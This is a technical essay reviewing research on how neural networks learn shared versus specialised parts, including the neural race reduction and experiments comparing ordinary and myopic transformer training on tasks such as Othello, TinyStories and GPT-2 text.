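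The third common meaning is that gradient descent learns simple structure before complex structure. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested this with simplified copies of a collection of children's stories. Each copy preserved only the statistical relations among up to 3, 9 or 33 tokens at a time. They trained a two-layer GPT-style model on the original stories and measured its loss on the copies during training. The loss stopped improving within the first 500 steps on copies that preserved only relations among a few tokens, but fell until the end of training on copies that preserved relations among more tokens. A model that predicts masked words from the text on both sides learned in the same order.

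Simple structure is hard to separate from frequent structure in natural data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks just learn frequent patterns first, and that these patterns happen to be simple. Frequency may be the more useful concept for explaining reuse, because a part that serves many contexts gets more training than a part that serves one.

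### The neural race reduction

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) shows mathematically how this difference in training can favour shared parts. It analyses gated deep linear networks, which have layers joined by weight matrices. Each layer and each connection has a gate that is either open or closed for a given input. As long as the gates stay the same, the output is a linear function of the input. The network can compute non-linear functions because different inputs open different gates.

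These networks resemble ordinary ones. A neuron with the common ReLU function outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it behaves like a linear neuron whose gate opens only for positive sums. The main difference is that a ReLU network learns when its neurons switch on, while Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand.

A pathway is a chain of connections from an input to an output. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over all pathways that run through it. Each pathway contributes the remaining error on the examples for which it is active, multiplied by the pathway's weights before and after the matrix. All else equal, a matrix that belongs to many pathways therefore learns faster.

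In the main example, a network has M input domains and M output domains, like a translation service that accepts several languages and can translate into any of them. Each data point uses one input domain and one output domain, so there are M² possible routes. The underlying task is the same on every route. Each domain has its own weight matrix, whose gate opens only when a data point uses that domain. All routes also pass through one hidden matrix, whose gate is always open.

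Suppose there are M input domains and training pairs each one with K of the output domains, covering the resulting K × M routes equally often. Each input matrix is used in K of these routes, so it is trained on 1/M of the examples, while the hidden matrix is used in every route and is trained on all of them.

The mapping from inputs to outputs can be split into independent components, each with a strength, or singular value. If the initial weights are small and suitably aligned, each component follows its own equations. Write B₁ for its strength in the input and output matrices, and B₂ for its strength in the hidden matrix:

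τ dB₁/dt = (1/M) · B₂B₁ · (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = B₁² · (S − B₂B₁²D)

S measures how strongly the component links inputs to correct outputs, D is the variance of the inputs along that component, and τ sets the overall speed of learning. The product B₂B₁² is the strength of a complete route through the input, hidden and output matrices. The expression in brackets is the remaining error, and learning stops when it reaches zero.

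Pathway counting enters the equations only through the factor 1/M, but this factor has a lasting effect. The equations imply that MB₁² − B₂² stays constant throughout training, so if both strengths start near zero, B₂ stays close to √M times B₁. The shared matrix therefore grows about √M times as much as the others. With seven domains and a target strength of 1, B₁ ends training at about 0.72 and B₂ at about 1.91.

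The equations so far assume that all routes use the hidden matrix in the same way. The network could instead reserve a separate part of its hidden layer for each route and still fit the training data perfectly. To compare these solutions, Saxe and colleagues let P routes share each part of the hidden layer. The factor in front of the equations becomes √P/M² for the input and output matrices and P/M² for the hidden matrix. With ten domains, going from separate parts (P = 1) to a fully shared layer (P = 100) raises this factor tenfold for the input and output matrices and a hundredfold for the hidden matrix. In a network with both kinds of pathway, the shared pathways remove most of the error before the separate ones have grown.

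A network with seven domains, trained to map each input domain to four output domains, also gave correct outputs on the untrained routes between domains. An item produced the same hidden representation whichever input domain it came through. In a simulation with ten domains, shared representations dominated reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes. With few routes, their speed advantage was too small for them to dominate reliably, and errors on untrained routes were large. Saxe and colleagues found roughly the same threshold on image datasets, where the domains were different rotations and permutations of the data.

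The threshold depends on the set-up, though. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a similar network on only 14 of 49 routes (29%), using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The network still learned the shared solution.

The size of the initial weights matters even more. With large initial weights, Saxe and colleagues' networks still fitted the training data but developed a different representation for each input domain and failed on untrained routes. Because strong random connections already provide enough features to solve the training tasks, gradient descent hardly has to change the hidden representation and the race never starts.

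The winning solution shows reuse without separation. The hidden matrix does the same job for all 49 routes, and removing it would break them all.

### A toy race and its limit

A smaller calculation, not from any of these papers, shows how completely a shared pathway can dominate. Suppose the correct output is always 1. The shared pathway is active on every example and another is active on only a tenth of them. Both start with a strength of 0.01. Each grows in proportion to its current strength, the share of examples on which it is active and the remaining error.

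While the error is close to 1, the shared pathway grows exponentially at a rate of 1 and the specialised pathway at 0.1. At these rates, the shared pathway nears full strength at time 4.6, when the specialised one has reached only about 0.016 and little error is left to train it. In a fuller calculation, growth slows as the error shrinks, so the shared pathway takes longer to finish. But both pathways slow by the same proportion, so the specialised one still ends at about 0.016.

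Now suppose the tenth of the examples that use the specialised pathway need an output of 2 instead of 1. The shared pathway soon settles near 1.1, the average target. This leaves an error of 0.9 on the special examples, which continues to train the specialised pathway. The specialised pathway reaches half of its final strength at about time 46, long after the shared one. Both pathways end with a strength of 1, so the shared pathway supplies the output of 1 common to all the examples and the specialised one adds the extra 1 that the special examples need.

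So specialised parts can still form when contexts need different outputs, even if shared parts have a head start. But in the toy race only one pathway can reduce the remaining error, while a real network can combine several. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) examines this case in ReLU networks. Each input specified an object and one of three contexts. Some correct outputs depended only on the object, while others were needed in only one context.

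No neuron in the trained networks was active in just one context. The networks behaved like a gated network with four pathways, one active in all three contexts and three active in two contexts each. Jarvis and colleagues proved that only this arrangement matched the loss curve, and that it learned faster than any other arrangement available to the network.

The table shows how such pathways can produce an output that should be 1 in context 1 and 0 elsewhere. The numbers are a simplified illustration, not measurements from a trained network.

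| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in all contexts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Active in 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | off |
| Active in 1 and 3 | 1/3 | off | 1/3 |
| Active in 2 and 3 | off | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the pathway for contexts 1 and 2 reduces the output to 2/3 in context 1 and to −1/3 in context 2. The pathways correct each other's errors, so no context has its own part that could be removed without affecting the others. Neuroscientists call a neuron's activity in several contexts mixed selectivity.

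The tendency became stronger with more contexts. With five contexts, each of the partly shared pathways was active in four. A second hidden layer did not change the pattern much. These results support porby's prediction of reuse but weaken the hope that reuse will come with separable abilities.

### Why rare skills come late

Growth rates that depend on how often a pathway is active also imply that models learn rare skills late. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) based a theory of language models on a similar idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model's abilities consist of discrete skills, that the model learns the most frequently needed skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k², for example, the tenth is needed a hundredth as often as the first, and the loss that remains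 after learning n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n. The total loss can then fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly. They observed this pattern on an artificial task made up of many small problems with different frequencies.

On this account, models learn rarer skills later, and a larger model or longer training lets them learn more of these skills. This implies that a sufficiently large model will develop specialised machinery for rare cases, provided that those cases need something the common skills don't supply.

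A rare skill can grow by reusing parts that a common skill has already developed. In the neural race, a matrix's gradient contains the product of the other weights on its pathway, so the gradient is larger when those weights are already strong. Suppose we add a rare eighth input domain, which requires the same task, to the trained network with seven domains. If the new domain's input matrix connects to the trained hidden and output matrices, their strengths multiply to 1.91 × 0.72, or about 1.4. If it instead connects to a private pathway whose weights all start at 0.01, the product is 0.0001. The initial gradient is therefore about 14,000 times larger through the shared machinery, however rare the domain is.

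This is a stronger reason to expect reuse than frequency alone, because it also applies to rare skills. But it requires that the common machinery already performs the right operation and the new domain's signal can reach it.

The delay for rare skills also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed Muon, which adjusts each update so that all its components have about the same size. In a simplified version of Muon, common and rare components grow at the same speed. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, used Muon to train it. Arguments based on the order of learning under ordinary gradient descent need separate evidence for models trained with Muon.

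### Shortcuts, spare capacity and routing

A preference for simple solutions need not lead to general modules, because it may favour a crude shortcut that predicts the training data well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks of several designs on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex features made no difference. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports a related problem in transformers, some of which failed to learn the true rule behind noisy data because they were biased toward a simpler one.

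More training data can rule out some shortcuts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing the training data into as few bits as possible, counting both the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, a general rule takes 1,000, and the shortcut needs an extra 0.1 bits of correction per example. The shortcut then takes fewer bits in total up to 9,000 examples, and the general rule takes fewer beyond that. Language models train on so much text that this favours general rules for common patterns. But a shortcut that never fails on the training data takes fewer bits however large the dataset is, and one that fails extremely rarely can take fewer even on a very large dataset.

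It is also hard to predict which solution counts as simple. Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits in which the position of one extra pixel also indicated the correct label. SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but when the pixel was bright, SGD relied on the pixel and Muon did better.

Superposition lets a model store specialised features in little space. If two features each occur on 1% of tokens and are independent, they occur together on only one token in 10,000, so their directions can overlap and rarely interfere. Limited space, which forced the one-number state to compromise, may therefore put little pressure on rare features. This weakens the argument that limited capacity favours reuse, but not the argument from learning speed, because a specialised feature with plenty of room still receives a training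 signal only when it is active.

Even if a large model has enough neurons to build separate machinery for every rare case, it may not do so. In Dragutinović and colleagues' version of the routing task, the hidden layer was large enough to memorise every trained pair of domains separately, but SGD found a shared solution with only four significant components, the minimum for the task. With the simplified version of Muon, the same network trained on the same data memorised the pairs. Both optimisers fitted the training data perfectly, so in this experiment the choice of optimiser determined whether the network reused machinery or duplicated it.

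A more serious objection is that the neural race leaves out the connections that sharing requires. A shared part needs inputs in a common format, a way to receive them at the right time and a way to send the results where they are needed. Saxe and colleagues supplied these connections by setting the gates by hand, so the network did not have to learn them. For example, an operation might take 100 weights, and connecting it to each task might take another 60. Two tasks would then need 220 weights with one shared copy and 200 with two private copies, if private copies need no extra connections. For ten tasks, the totals would be 700 and 1,000. Sharing therefore saves weights when an operation is large or widely needed, but small, rarely used operations may take fewer weights to duplicate.

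The residual stream and attention give transformers some of this routing, but training still has to find the queries and keys that control attention. The neural race mathematics does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a good routing scheme as quickly as it trains the shared part.

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that learning may not favour shared machinery. Its datasets described each object both by features, such as size, shape and colour, and by a unique code. Part of the correct output depended only on the features. The smallest example had eight objects with three two-valued features. A network that used only the features to produce that part of the output could usually learn it from four objects, because a random four provide enough information 91% of the time, whereas a network that relied on the unique codes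 had to be trained on all eight.

Ordinary linear networks did not learn to use only the features on any dataset of this type. Networks with built-in modules did, but only when their modules exactly matched the structure of the data. Jarvis and colleagues found the same tendency in a non-linear network that labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

These results are compatible with the neural race results. The routing networks generalised to new routes because their gates already separated the domains, so they only had to learn the shared mapping. Without a suitable division, gradient descent used whatever correlations reduced the loss fastest, including the unique codes. The theory therefore better supports the claim that training reuses parts within a good routing scheme than the claim that training discovers such a scheme.

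### From linear networks to transformers

Gradients add up over every use of a weight in a transformer, exactly as they do in the theory. A component that helps in many contexts therefore receives gradient from all of them, as long as those contexts push its weights in the same direction. If one context would raise a weight and another would lower it, their contributions cancel and sharing slows learning.

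The precise results do not carry over to transformers. The factor of √M depends on linear layers, fixed gates and a task that is identical on every route. The 40% threshold differs even among simple networks. A transformer's attention pattern also changes during training, so the set of pathways changes along with the weights.

Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a model closer to a real transformer, a simplified attention layer without the usual step that makes the attention weights add up to one. When the initial weights are small, ordinary gradient descent trains the layer's heads one at a time, while a simplified version of the Muon optimiser trains them all at once. They then trained small two-layer transformers with standard attention to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The transformer trained with SGD relied mostly on one head, and it learned to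 count in steps of −2, which never occurred in training, almost as well as in steps of 2. The one trained with Muon used both heads more evenly and did poorly on the new step.

That is direct evidence that the training procedure can affect reuse in a transformer, but the model was tiny and the task had an obvious shared rule. Developers do not usually train large language models with SGD, which is unstable at that scale, and many use Adam. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size (root mean square) of its recent gradients, which partly cancels the advantage of frequent use. If a weight receives a gradient of 1 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest, its average gradient is 0.1, but the typical size of its gradients is 0.32. Its step is then about a third as large as that of a weight that receives a gradient of 1 every time, whereas with SGD it would be a tenth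 as large. With large batches, nearly every batch contains some of the relevant examples, and the gap almost disappears.

Shared parts still have some advantages under Adam. A rare skill takes less learning if it can use an existing circuit, and weight decay penalises duplicate circuits. But it is a conjecture that these effects are strong enough to organise a large language model into widely reused parts. The theory establishes a plausible mechanism, and only measurements on trained transformers can show how strongly it affects them.

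This mathematics doesn't involve later tokens, so the race also applies to a model trained myopically. Later losses could strengthen the effect by adding uses. If twenty later positions use a head's output at "Okafor", that head's weights receive gradient from all twenty. How much this adds in practice depends on how much a transformer prepares for later positions.

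## Experiments that cut the signal from later tokens

Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic transformers first on an artificial task that rewards preparation, and then on ordinary text.

### A task that rewards preparation

In the artificial task, the model receives a random number x and a switch at each of 64 positions. When the switch is off, the correct output is the number itself. When it is on, which happens with probability p, the correct output at position n is

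yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A number's sine therefore helps only at the ten positions after it. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine in its first layer, as the number arrives, and use its second layer to add up the previous ten. Without this preparation, the second layer has to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once. That is much harder for a layer of the same size, because it has to approximate a function of ten variables instead of one.

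Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary and a myopic model for each of four values of p. The table gives the losses divided by p. For comparison, always answering zero gives 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. Linear probes of the ordinary models showed that, after the first layer, the residual stream at each position encoded the sine of that position's number but not of any earlier number. After the second layer, it encoded the ten previous sines along a single direction, as it would if it stored their sum. The probes could not have computed the sines from the input numbers, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation.

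At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, yet the model computes it anyway. Training can therefore preserve preparation that is useful in only a tenth of cases, at least when it takes few resources and nothing else can replace it. This supports the earlier caveat that a rarely useful part may still be worth having if it helps a lot when used.

The solution also reuses computation, because the model computes each sine once and up to ten later positions can read it. But a small model has hardly any other way to solve the task, so the result doesn't show that losses on later tokens favour reuse when other solutions are available.

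Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. The ordinary and myopic models were both reliable when the first number had at most three digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

A further test used numbers of at most five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved to 99% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, which leaves spare capacity at their positions, but only the losses on later tokens can train the model to use that capacity for the multiplication. The longer input probably also made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right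 digits.

### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For their experiments on ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each sequence was at most 64 tokens long.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Second model that reads a frozen ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
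| Model without information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit of context remains when the model isn't trained to prepare information for later positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model of this size relies mainly on breadcrumbs, and the third row supports that conclusion. The second model, used to measure the local myopia bonus, improved by only 0.02, so the ordinary model sacrifices very little accuracy at the current position to help later ones.

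Still, a myopia gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability, as a geometric average, which is not negligible. On longer texts from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the first few positions and then fell behind. This fits a trade-off in which the ordinary model uses some of its capacity at early positions to prepare for later predictions. The experiment used windows of only 64 tokens, so it could not show what happens over thousands.

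The gap also measures only the effect on the loss. Two models can reach nearly the same loss with quite different internal computations, so even with a gap of 0.12, the losses on later tokens could greatly change how the model is organised internally.

### Does the gap grow with size?

Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run used 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between the two grew with model size, which suggests that larger models rely more on preparation.

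Every Pythia run started from a checkpoint that had already gone through ordinary pre-training, because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from random weights. The experiment therefore measured the effect of cutting the signal from later tokens after pre-training, which could be smaller or larger than the true myopia gap. A myopic run may keep features that losses at later tokens created during pre-training, which would make the measured gap too small. Or it may damage those features and then have too little data to find a good myopic solution, which would make the gap too large.

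The training settings also varied with model size. The largest model trained on batches of 64 sequences and the smallest on batches of 512, so the largest received eight times as many updates, at a fifth of the learning rate. Both versions at each size used the same settings, so comparisons within a size are fair. The trend across sizes is less certain because the two versions had more updates over which to diverge in the larger models.

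Wu and colleagues also measured the gradient at public checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The part from each position's own loss was consistently larger than the part from losses at later positions. The smaller part can still determine whether some features exist. In the sine task, computing the sine of a position's number does not reduce that position's own loss, so that loss would not counteract even a weak signal from later positions.

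### Features with no immediate use

Rofin and colleagues asked which individual features depend on later losses. They used two small tasks. In both, each sequence has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten output tokens. In Majority, the outputs repeat the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often followed "A" in the random part. After C A B C C A B A C C, the correct output is C in Majority and B in Conditioned Majority.

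During the random part, no feature helps predict the next token. The two tracked features, "the most frequent token so far" and "the preceding token is A", are therefore useful only later.

They trained two-layer transformers with and without the myopic cut. Each version used either one set of weights for all positions or separate sets for the random and output parts, which they call untied training. The table shows accuracy on the first output token, averaged over ten random seeds.

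| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shared weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, separate weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic, shared weights | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, separate weights | 0.96 | 0.76 |

A single attention layer can solve Majority by counting tokens, so the task needs no preparation. Conditioned Majority needs the same two steps as the circuit in the Dr Okafor example. The first layer marks every token that comes after "A", and the second gathers the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help any position predict its next token, so only later losses can train the model to make it. The myopic models' failure is direct evidence that some circuits exist because of later losses. But those models still got three quarters of the answers right, so a cruder method must solve much of the task.

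Probes found that the two features were weakest at the random positions in the models with both interventions, and stronger there in models that kept either later losses or shared weights. In Majority, the feature came mainly from the shared part of the gradient until the tenth token, where it first helps with the immediate prediction and the direct part became the main source.

On Conditioned Majority, the ordinary model with separate weights represented the feature slightly better than the one with shared weights, and pre-caching clearly produced that feature. In the shared-weight model, no part of the gradient clearly dominated. Rofin and colleagues suspect that signals from the output positions led this model to a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut. If so, reusing weights across positions made the model's circuit less clean.

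### An uneven picture of the Othello board

The board game Othello provides a more complex test of features that are useful only later. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and capturing each other's discs. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. Researchers had already found that such models, known as OthelloGPT, represent the state of the board, although their input lists only the moves.

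Rofin and colleagues counted an occupied square as useful at a given point in a game if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and as useless otherwise. They then calculated how much each part of the gradient contributed to the representation of useful and useless squares over all of training. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these contributions. A positive number means that part of the gradient pushed the representation towards its final form.

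| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The immediate loss helped the model learn the useful squares but had no detectable effect on the useless ones. The model still learned the useless squares, through later losses (pre-caching) and shared weights. Judging by the interval midpoints, shared weights contributed about three and a half times as much as pre-caching, though the intervals overlap slightly. Some of the shared-weight contribution may come from later losses that reached the weights through other positions.

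Rofin and colleagues trained only one Othello model for this analysis, so the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. They also measured influence only for the 16 central squares and at every fourth move.

The results help reconcile earlier findings about OthelloGPT. Some researchers reported that it represents the board coherently, but Vafa and colleagues found its representations fragile, especially for distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves. Both findings would follow if the model represented useful squares better than useless ones. Probes found this difference in every layer, and it grew with depth.

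This complicates porby's picture of general preparation, because the state at each position is a compromise between general and immediate uses. A fully general state would record every square equally well, since almost any disc may matter a few moves later. Here, later losses and shared weights broadened what the model represented, while the immediate loss made it more precise about whatever the next move depended on.

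Myopic training made the board representation much weaker. But the myopic run was unstable and never reached the ordinary model's performance, so poor training may partly explain the weaker representation.

### Syntax and story position in TinyStories

Rofin and colleagues also trained small four-layer language models on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten random seeds, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 means that the myopic model gave the correct token less than half the probability that the ordinary model did, as a geometric average.

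Despite this large gap, probes found about the same syntax in both models. Rofin and colleagues tested the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations, such as whether a word is the subject of its sentence. Direct influence was clearly larger than pre-cached influence for both groups in every layer. Simple syntax therefore seems to be a breadcrumb, like the plural marking of "dogs" in the earlier example.

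The exception was a token's position in the original story. In the middle two layers, pre-cached influence on this feature exceeded direct influence. The pre-cached influence appeared abruptly during training, which may mark the formation of a circuit that uses the feature. Knowing whether a story is beginning or ending could plausibly help the model predict many later words.

But the experiment leaves most of the gap unexplained. If both models handle syntax about equally well, the myopic model must be worse at something that the 20 syntactic features don't capture. Multi-step circuits, like the one in Conditioned Majority, are a plausible candidate, but Rofin and colleagues did not look for them in these models. They describe pre-caching as necessary for coherent text, but their evidence is the loss rather than a comparison of generated stories.

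### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2

Retraining a large language model to trace its gradients would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They removed one feature at a time at a single token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their ratio Q is

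Q = total change in later predictions ÷ change in the immediate prediction

A feature with a Q of 10 has a combined effect on the later predictions ten times as large as its effect on the immediate one. The measurements covered about ten tokens after the removal. Rofin and colleagues excluded features with little effect, which left 14,565.

Features with very high or very low ratios tended to concern code or the formal structure of text. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had a Q of about 13,700, while one for web code that refers to scripts and stylesheets had a Q of 0.002. The ratios varied more among formal features, where one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 5.1, compared with 3.4 for the rest. Artificially strengthening features with high ratios made the model write more code and punctuation, but strengthening those with low ratios did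 not.

Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal tasks require more preparation because parsing a program involves keeping track of structure. That is plausible, but predictable tokens could also raise Q. If the next token in a program is almost certain, removing a feature barely changes the immediate prediction. Dividing the later effect by that tiny change gives a very large Q even if the later effect is moderate.

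Q also cannot show where a feature came from. It approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence only near the finished model, and only assuming the model fits its data perfectly. A feature could have developed because it helped with the next token and later become useful mainly at other positions.

Finally, Rofin and colleagues tested whether features with high ratios help to predict particular future tokens. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from the residual stream, and checked which feature directions the maps relied on. Features with higher Q contributed less at every distance. Rofin and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than deliberate preparation.

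On a reading that fits porby's argument better, a feature can help prepare for later tokens without predicting them. The previous-token head's record that "Dr" came before "Okafor" is useful if another "Dr" appears, but it doesn't show which word will come five words later. Information that helps in many possible continuations may be a poor guide to which one will occur, in which case a linear map trained to predict one particular token would gain little from it. The negative correlation is therefore evidence against the idea that pre-cached features are mainly forecasts, but not against preparation in general.

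### Why one gap is six times the other

The TinyStories experiment partly replicates the GPT-2 result, since removing the signal from later losses again increased the loss on text. The increase was 0.76, compared with 0.12 for GPT-2, but the experiments differ in too many ways for the two increases to be compared directly.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO | TinyStories |
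| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Length of the residual stream vector | 768 | 128 |
| Updates | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

The data could matter because short children's stories mention the same few characters and objects repeatedly, so a circuit that prepares to copy a name would often be useful. This is a guess, since neither experiment has been run on the other's data.

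In the Pythia runs, larger models had larger gaps, but here the smaller model has the larger gap, so model size alone does not explain the difference. Depth might explain the reversal, because a four-layer model has few layers in which to compute something at the position where it is needed, and so relies more on what it computed at earlier positions.

The TinyStories models also trained only briefly. If myopic models learn more slowly, longer training could narrow the gap. The loss curves don't show whether it would, but they show that the gap opened very early.

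Another possible cause is where each study cut the gradient. Wu and colleagues cut it before the key and value weights, while Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after them. The table shows which weights the loss at a later position can train through attention to an earlier one.

| Weights | Ordinary training | Cut before keys and values | Cut after keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower layers that write the earlier state | yes | no | no |
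| Key and value weights that read it | yes | yes | no |
| Query and output weights at the later position | yes | yes | yes |

In the Dr Okafor example, both cuts stop the loss at the second "Dr" from training the previous-token head to leave its record at "Okafor". With the earlier cut, the induction head can still learn key weights that detect whatever is recorded there. With the later cut, it can adjust only its queries and how it uses the values it receives.

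If the training code follows the description, the later cut therefore both prevents preparation and makes breadcrumbs harder to use. Some of the 0.76 would then reflect poor use of earlier tokens rather than missing preparation. The gap opens early, which fits this explanation, because a language model has to use preceding words from the start.

The Majority task is evidence against a strong version of this hypothesis. A myopic model with shared weights solved it perfectly, so cutting the signal from later tokens doesn't prevent a model from using past ones. But Majority has only three distinct tokens, and a model can solve it by attending equally to all past tokens. Ordinary text has thousands of distinct tokens and requires the model to find the relevant ones.

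A small experiment could separate these explanations by training both the TinyStories model and the GPT-2 model with each cut on each dataset. If the gap on TinyStories fell from 0.76 to near 0.12 when only the cut changed, the cut would be the main cause. The TinyStories model has fewer than a million weights outside its token tables and trained for only 1,000 updates, so its runs would take very little compute.

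### The missing comparison of reuse

Conditioned Majority and the sine task show that later losses can create features and circuits that would not otherwise develop. This is not enough to establish porby's claim that later losses make the model's parts more reusable. Wu and colleagues used loss, probes and correlations, and Rofin and colleagues added a measure of how gradients influence features. Neither study tested whether ordinary models use the same parts for more tasks than myopic models do, or whether removing a part harms fewer of their abilities.

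Counting shared parts in the existing ordinary and myopic models would not be a fair test, because the myopic models predict worse, and a weaker model may share more or less for reasons unrelated to later losses. A better experiment would compare models with equal loss, either by stopping the ordinary model early, once it matches the myopic one, or by giving the myopic model more parameters until it catches up. Early stopping leaves the ordinary model with less training, and extra parameters give the myopic model more room for duplicate parts, so a result would be convincing only if it appeared in both comparisons.

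The training data should include several tasks that need the same operation, such as copying surnames, variable names and quoted phrases. The experimenter would ablate each attention head and measure how much the loss rises on each task. If the ordinary model used the same four heads for all three tasks, while the myopic model used a different four for each, that would support porby's claim. If both models shared the same number of heads across tasks, the sharing would have to come from something other than later losses, such as frequent use or a preference for small weights. If the myopic model shared more heads, that would suggest that later losses encourage specialised preparation instead.

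The models also need to perform equally well on each task, because models with the same total loss can differ widely on individual tasks. A myopic model that can't copy at all has no copying heads to share, and we couldn't infer anything about modularity from their absence. Some of the tasks should therefore rely on operations that help with the immediate prediction, so that both models can learn them.

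The experimenter could also vary the strength of the signal from later losses by multiplying the gradient that flows back to earlier positions by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If later losses cause reuse, more tasks should depend on each head as this factor increases, among models with equal loss.

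## Experiments on data built from known parts

Nobody has a complete list of the parts that make up ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether a language model has found them. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating training data from a few known processes, facts or rules. They can then look for those parts inside the trained network, which tests for a factored representation. They can also leave some combinations of parts out of training and test the network on them later, which tests for reuse. A network that uses the same computation wherever a part occurs should handle new combinations, while one that has memorised each combination should fail.

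### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) looked inside small transformers for the parts their training data was built from. They started from the predictive vector, a list of numbers that summarises everything in the text so far that helps predict the rest. If two contexts have the same predictive vector, any given continuation has the same probability after either one.

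Suppose a sequence depends on two hidden machines, each in state 1 or state 2. Given the context, the first machine is 70% likely to be in state 1 and the second is 40% likely to be. If the machines are independent, the four combinations of states have probabilities 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. A joint code records these probabilities, which takes three numbers because the four add up to one. A factored code records only 0.7 and 0.4, from which all four can be calculated.

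The factored code loses information when the machines are correlated. If two machines are certain to be in the same state, and both states are equally likely, the code stores 0.5 for each machine. It would store the same numbers if the machines were unrelated, so it doesn't record that their states match.

A joint code grows much faster than a factored one as the number of processes increases. In the main experiment, Shai and colleagues ran five hidden processes side by side. Three of them emitted one of three symbols at each step, and the other two emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols had its own token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The model received only the token's identity, so nothing in the input showed which tokens had symbols in common. Each process requires a vector of three numbers, two of which can vary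 freely. A joint code for all five processes therefore varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored code varies in 5 × 2 = 10.

The model was a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, trained on sequences of eight tokens. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. During training, this number dropped sharply and then settled at 11. By the same measure, a factored code should need 10 dimensions and a joint code 135.

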